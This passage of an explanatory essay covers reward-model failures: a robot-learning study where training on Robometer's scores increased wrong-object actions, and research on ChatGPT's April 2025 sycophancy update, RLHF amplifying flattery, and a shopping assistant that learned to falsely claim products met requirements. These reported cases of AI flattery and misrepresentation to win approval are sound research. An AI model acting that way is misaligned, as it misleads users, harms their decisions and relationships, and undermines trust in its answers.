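Robometer's developers recommend a training method that ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success passes 0.6. This method increased wrong-object failures by 11.1 points. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of wrong-object failures passed that threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

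Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a physical robot arm without further training. Each condition had 120 trials.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on simulator's measurement | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |

The 14.2-point gap between the two trained groups is uncertain (95% interval 4.2 to 25.0), but all three policies trained on Robometer opened the wrong drawer more often than any of the three control policies.

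### Why the usual checks missed the problem

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the policy's success rate rises during training. Robometer passed both checks.

A standard measure of how well scores separate successes from failures is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer achieved 0.850 overall, but when the comparison included only wrong-object failures, it achieved 0.539, close to chance.

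The overall figure is a weighted average over the different failures. Of the 424 failures, 72 were wrong-object failures. The other 352 mostly showed little progress, and Robometer separated them from successes with a result of 0.914:

(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

Even if Robometer had scored every wrong-object failure above every success, the overall result would still have been about 0.76.

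Luo and colleagues rescored 3,584 stored attempts with different instructions to find out what Robometer's scores depended on. The table shows the average estimated probability of success.

| Instruction | Successful attempts at the middle drawer | Wrong-object failures (upper drawer) |
|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0.679 | 0.619 |
| Open the top drawer | 0.747 | 0.602 |
| Pick up the cup | 0.012 | 0.017 |

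The scores depended heavily on whether the instruction was about drawers, but hardly on which drawer it named. When the instruction named the top drawer, opening the middle one scored higher than opening the top one. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle drawer higher, with an average of 4.91 compared with 4.83 for the top one.

The interaction formula from the first section shows how far Robometer was from the right pattern. For the two drawer instructions, the interaction between the named drawer and the opened drawer is:

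0.679 − 0.619 − 0.747 + 0.602 = −0.085

If the right drawer always scored 1 and the wrong one 0, the result would be 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. Some of the upper-drawer attempts opened the drawer only a little further, so a good evaluator's result might be below 2, but it should still be clearly positive. Robometer receives the instruction and the video together, so its network could represent the interaction between them, but it had not learned that interaction for these drawers.

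### Which outcomes become more common

Why did training increase wrong-object failures even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes? The explanation starts from the KL-penalized reward in the first section, averaged over attempts:

average reward − β × KL distance from the starting policy

Moving a little probability toward an attempt with reward r changes this objective, apart from a constant, by:

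r − β × log(new probability / starting probability)

At the best policy, this quantity must be equal for all attempts. Otherwise, moving probability from an attempt where it is lower to one where it is higher would improve the objective. Solving for the new probability gives the exponential rule that the first section stated without a derivation:

new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) × constant

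The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. For a group of attempts with the same outcome, the rule becomes:

new share = old share × (average of exp(r/β) in the group) / (average of exp(r/β) over all attempts)

When β is large, optimization is weak and exp(r/β) is approximately 1 + r/β. The formula then simplifies to:

new share ≈ old share × (1 + (group's mean reward − overall mean reward) / β)

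Under weak optimization, an outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean, even if it scores lower than success. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer's mean score was 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, so by this rule those failures should become more common.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose every attempt had its group's mean score and β were 0.5. The mean for other failures, about 0.18, follows from the reported figures.

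| Outcome | Mean score | Share before | exp(score/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.64 | 17.2% | 3.60 | 29.7% |
| Wrong-object failure | 0.61 | 14.1% | 3.39 | 22.9% |
| Other failure | 0.18 | 68.8% | 1.44 | 47.4% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both become more common, while other failures become less common. A stronger KL penalty would slow the growth in wrong-object failures, but also the growth in successes.

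Luo and colleagues did a more exact calculation with each attempt's own score, and set β to match the actual rise in reward. It predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, including three repetitions, the actual increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The prediction is approximate because the training limited the size of each update instead of applying this penalty, and because a policy can learn behavior it didn't show at the start.

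Under strong optimization, the highest scores matter more than the averages. In a restricted version of the drawer experiment, training could only choose which of 24 fixed patterns of random noise to feed into an unchanged policy. Many of the top scores went to wrong-object failures. In one run, these failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 trials, while successes fell from 12 to 4. This is ordinary overoptimization, and a developer who tracked the success rate would have noticed it. The milder case is harder to notice because success is still rising.

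### Predicting the result for a stacking task

The researchers worked out the Robometer explanation for the drawers after training, so they also needed to test the rule on results they hadn't seen. For this test, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy had learned from demonstrations that stacked the decoy half the time, and it chose between the cubes mainly by their position on the table.

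Robometer's scores for the starting policy's stacks also depended on position. These are the averages when the decoy was nearly the same red as the target:

| Cube that the robot stacked | Taken from first position | Taken from second position |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Near-red decoy | 0.52 | 0.67 |

Taking the cube from the second position raised the score more than choosing the right cube did, so a decoy taken from the second position scored higher than the target taken from the first. Luo and colleagues predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often if the target was in the first position and the near-red decoy in the second, but not if the cubes were swapped.

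They also predicted no increase when the target was in the first position and training used both near-red and blue decoys. Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue decoy. The policy used the same position preference for both colors, so those low scores would push the policy back toward the first position, where the target was.

| Placement | Prediction for wrong-object stacks | Before training | After training |
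|---|---|---|---|
| Target first, near-red decoy | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Target second, near-red decoy | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Target first, near-red and blue decoys | No increase | 18% | 0% |

All three predictions were right. In the first placement, training on the simulator's record of correct stacks eliminated wrong-object stacks, so Robometer again caused the increase to 69%.

However, applying the rule requires knowing which outcomes compete. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure could replace any other outcome, so the researchers compared its score with the overall mean. In the stacking task, choosing one cube mostly meant not choosing the other, so they compared decoy stacks with target stacks. In the second placement, decoy stacks averaged 0.52 and all attempts averaged 0.34, so using the overall mean again would have led the researchers to wrongly predict an increase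 in decoy stacks.

### A check before training

The rule needs only attempts by the starting policy, so developers can use it before they train anything:

1. Run the starting policy.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score the attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the mean score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace.

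In these experiments the check took 120 to 512 attempts, far fewer than a training run. On the drawer task, RoboReward-8B gave wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 overall, and the check correctly predicted that these failures would increase. The check was right in all nine studies where Luo and colleagues applied it to full policy training, and they made seven of those predictions before training.

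The check also works without a simulator if people label the videos. On the starting policy's physical trials, Robometer's mean score was 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall. But someone has to decide in advance which kind of failure to look for, much as a rubric writer has to think of the right criteria. The check also can't measure failures that the starting policy never produces.

Not every combination of reward model and task has this problem, either. In the restricted experiments, which used both tasks and included an older image-text scorer called LIV, wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 training runs.

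### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also found a way to repair the reward without retraining Robometer. After an attempt, a program edits the simulator's record of the scene to return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its initial position. It then redraws the eight frames, and Robometer scores the new images. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, that drawer appears as it did at the start, and the attempt no longer looks like progress.

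On the starting policy's attempts, this lowered the mean score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while the mean for successes hardly changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training on the new scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, almost the same results as training on the simulator's measurement. Wrong-object stacks fell to zero in the stacking placement where they had risen to 69%, and success there rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, policies trained this way in simulation had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials.

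Redrawing the frames without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from resetting the objects. A simpler rule gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved more than a millimeter. Nearly all of the starting drawer policy's successes had nudged another drawer, and under this rule success fell from 88 to 25 of 512 trials.

The repair requires a simulator that records the position of every object. It is harder to edit a camera recording of a real attempt to show one drawer closed again, although a policy can train in simulation and then run on a real robot, as it did here. The program must also be able to identify the objects named in the instruction.

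The repair resets the rest of the scene, which hides part of the outcome from the evaluator. This is harmless when the other objects don't matter, but when they do, the evaluator lacks information it needs to score the whole outcome. A robot that opened the right drawer and knocked over a glass would get the same score as one that opened the drawer and left the glass standing.

### What the training data contained

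Luo and colleagues trace the error to the reward models' training data and recommend adding examples in which a robot performs the same action on another object in the scene. Because the action in these examples is correct, a model can reject them only by checking the object.

Their experiments don't show that such examples were missing, though. Robometer's training data included the examples that Lee and colleagues had made by changing instructions. Its developers also chose one dataset partly because many scenes contained several possible objects, such as a lighter and a darker tray, which could help the model learn to tell whether the robot had handled the right one. There may have been too few useful examples, or the model may not have learned enough from them. Many of the videos paired with the wrong instruction probably also showed a different action, so the model could often reject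 them without checking the object.

The policy was already producing this combination before training. It opened the wrong drawer in 14% of trials, and both reward models gave those attempts high scores. Training made the mistake more common, which can happen even when the reward model's training data includes the combination.

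## The GPT-4o sycophancy update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and had to withdraw the update within days because the model had become too eager to please. A robot's attempt to open a drawer takes seconds, so one video can show all of it. But an evaluator that reads every word of a chatbot's reply may still be judging only a small part of the outcome, because the reply is usually one of many in a conversation and its effects can last for months.

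### Good test results and a quick rollback

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the more detailed of the company's two accounts. OpenAI trains its chatbots on several reward signals, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

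The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users had reacted well, and later called that decision wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

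### Three changes and their combination

In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that the changes "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined". The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This could be an organic unity, in which good parts form a bad whole, or the effects of the changes could simply have added up. Suppose 10% of replies are flattering, each of three changes adds 4 percentage points, and testers notice a problem only above 20%. Any one change gives 14% and passes the test, while all three give 22% and fail, even though the changes don't interact in their effect on flattery. To distinguish the two explanations, OpenAI would need to compare models trained with each change alone and with the changes combined. Neither account reports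 such a comparison.

### A whole-response score inside a sum

A thumbs-up is a verdict on a complete reply, but it becomes one component among several when developers add it to other rewards. OpenAI hasn't published its formula. It does say that the signals have relative weights, which suggests something like:

total reward = primary reward + w × user-feedback reward

Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. An honest reply gets a primary reward of 3 and a feedback reward of 0, while a flattering one gets 1 and 3. If the weight on the feedback reward, w, is 0.5, the honest reply scores higher, 3 to 2.5. If w is 1, the flattering reply scores higher, 4 to 3, although the primary rewards haven't changed.

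A smaller w would fix this example, but there is a problem that no weight can fix. When a reply is accurate, it is better if the user likes it. When a reply is false, it may be worse if the user likes it, because the user is then more likely to act on it. These values are invented:

| Reply | True value | Accuracy + approval |
|---|---|---|
| False and disliked | 0 | 0 |
| False and liked | −2 | 1 |
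| Accurate and disliked | 1 | 1 |
| Accurate and liked | 2 | 2 |

The interaction is 2 − 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, which is large enough that approval adds value to an accurate reply but reduces the value of a false one. Training on the sum favors making false replies more pleasing if approval has any positive weight, and ignores approval even where it is useful if the weight is zero. The total would be wrong even if both signals measured whole replies perfectly. Developers could avoid this by counting approval only when a reply passes a test of accuracy, but that rule is not a sum of separate scores.

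Meta has been cautious about using such ratings. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The researchers' main reward model learned from the choices of trained annotators. They also built models to predict what users would do, but used only two of these predictions: whether a user would give a thumbs-up, and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. They used these two to select training examples, and they call the use of such signals in reinforcement learning an open question.

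### One reply in a longer conversation

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts more emphasis on time. It says OpenAI gave too much weight to immediate feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes as they keep talking to it.

Suppose a novelist shows a chatbot ten drafts, and rates encouraging replies 5 and critical ones 4. Ten encouraging replies total 50 points, while nine encouraging and one critical total 49, so a system that maximizes the rating of each reply will choose encouragement every time. But if the criticism points out a flaw that would have ruined the book, the second set is far more valuable. The value of criticism also depends on the other replies, since a tenth harsh review in a row might make the novelist give up. This is a smaller version of Heathwood's question about a life and its days.

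A reward model usually receives the earlier part of the conversation, so it could learn to favor criticism when there has been too little of it. Adding up scores does no harm if the input contains everything that matters, as in the example of the key and the treasure. But the input can't include what the user does afterwards, and it may leave out the user's other conversations. People also usually give their ratings before they know how things turned out.

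Training on single replies is also much easier. Nie and colleagues kept the conversation history fixed and optimized only the final response, so they didn't have to simulate full conversations. According to *Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimize language models for users' well-being, preference labels from a single session are cheap to collect. Longer-term outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into frequent training signals.

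### How training amplifies agreement

The incident also has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve organic unities: users rewarded flattery, so training produced more of it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They start from the exponential rule that explained the wrong drawers and apply it to replies that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, the share of such replies changes by approximately:

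p × (1 − p) × (mean reward for agreeing − mean reward for correcting) / β

Here p is the share before training, and β is the strength of the KL penalty. If the model agrees with the false belief half the time, p × (1 − p) is 0.25. If it agrees 2% of the time, p × (1 − p) is about 0.02, so the same bias in the reward has less than a tenth of the effect.

To measure the bias, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies amplified the reward model's existing tendency. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy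 became more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less common on the others.

The researchers used different instructions to produce the two sets of replies, so the reward models may have been responding partly to an encouraging style rather than to agreement itself. The models were also small, with at most about 7 billion parameters.

Thumbs-up ratings may be especially prone to this bias because ChatGPT users rate replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger in that situation, since someone with a false belief may prefer a reply that agrees with it, but they haven't tested this.

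Their proposed remedy is a penalty:

corrected reward = reward − λ × (reply agrees) × (user is wrong)

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The product is an interaction, like the term 8xy in the museum example, so agreeing with a user who is right carries no penalty. A reward model could learn this interaction on its own, but not if raters prefer agreement even when the user is mistaken.

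Shapira and colleagues prove that, with a suitable λ, the penalty prevents training from increasing sycophancy while changing the trained policy as little as possible, measured by KL distance. They haven't tried the penalty in training. It requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, which is difficult when the agreement is only implied.

Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy, though. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, some before and some after the training that turns them into assistants. Even the untuned models moved their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and a professor's claim moved them more than an unreliable person's. But the untuned models largely kept their answers when a user simply objected, while every later version gave them up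 more often. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that two forms of sycophancy increased during training against a preference model, while a third showed no clear trend.

### What flattering advice does to people

Users might be right to prefer agreeable replies if these did them no harm. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether such replies do harm when people seek advice about personal conflicts. They first found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, on average. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of online posts where the community had judged the writer to be wrong.

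The researchers then randomly assigned 2,405 people across three experiments to receive sycophantic or non-sycophantic advice. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

| Effect of sycophantic advice | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
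| Feeling in the right | +43% to +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −21% to −28% | −10% |

Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After non-sycophantic advice, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic advice. Yet people rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more willing to use the same adviser again.

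The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from the disapproval in the other replies. They also measured people's intentions shortly after the advice, not whether people later made up with the other person. Still, the advice that got better ratings left people less willing to repair their relationships, and a system trained on those ratings would learn to give more such advice.

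This harm can also occur without an organic unity. The person on the other side of the conflict gives no rating, so the score omits the effect on them. If someone could measure that effect, an additive score could include it as a separate term and penalize the sycophantic advice.

### Feedback after the consequences

Developers could try to solve both problems by judging a longer stretch of events. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing what happened to the user. In the main experiments, a user with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asks a shopping assistant about three products and decides whether to buy one. A language model then simulates the outcome, and the evaluator, also a language model, compares the assistant's service with another assistant's.

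Training on feedback the evaluator gave before seeing the outcome raised satisfaction but made the purchases worse. The assistant learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't. Training on feedback given after the simulated outcome improved both satisfaction and the purchases.

Liang and colleagues then tested assistants trained in each way on 200 people. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether any product they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Purchase value is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

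| Measure | Immediate feedback in training | Feedback after simulated outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a developer who collected only those ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the better assistant. This is strong evidence that judging a longer stretch of events can help, at least when the outcome is as clear as whether a television has 8K resolution.

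The method requires a simulated user and a model of what happens next. Liang and colleagues argue that the assistant can't gain by raising false hopes, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant claimed about the product. But the simulated outcome can still be wrong. If the simulation wrongly predicts that people are happier after cutting off a difficult relative, training will favor advice to do so. The researchers also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for situations with many stages and complicated causes, which would include most personal conflicts.

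Measuring real outcomes avoids the errors of simulating them, but developers still have to choose which outcomes to measure. After the incident, OpenAI planned to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. Meta already tested each new version of its chatbots on users for seven days. One test exposed overoptimization, because the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9% even though a reward model preferred the new version's replies in 70.7% of comparisons. But engagement is a poor measure of whether advice was good. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were about 13% more willing to return to a sycophantic adviser, so a week of usage data could favor flattery just as thumbs-up ratings do.

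Ratings of longer periods also provide less information about each reply. Someone who sends ten messages a day receives 3,650 replies in a year, and a single rating for the year gives little indication of which ones helped. The rating may also come too late to be useful for the model that wrote them. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so a user rating a whole year would be judging replies from several versions.
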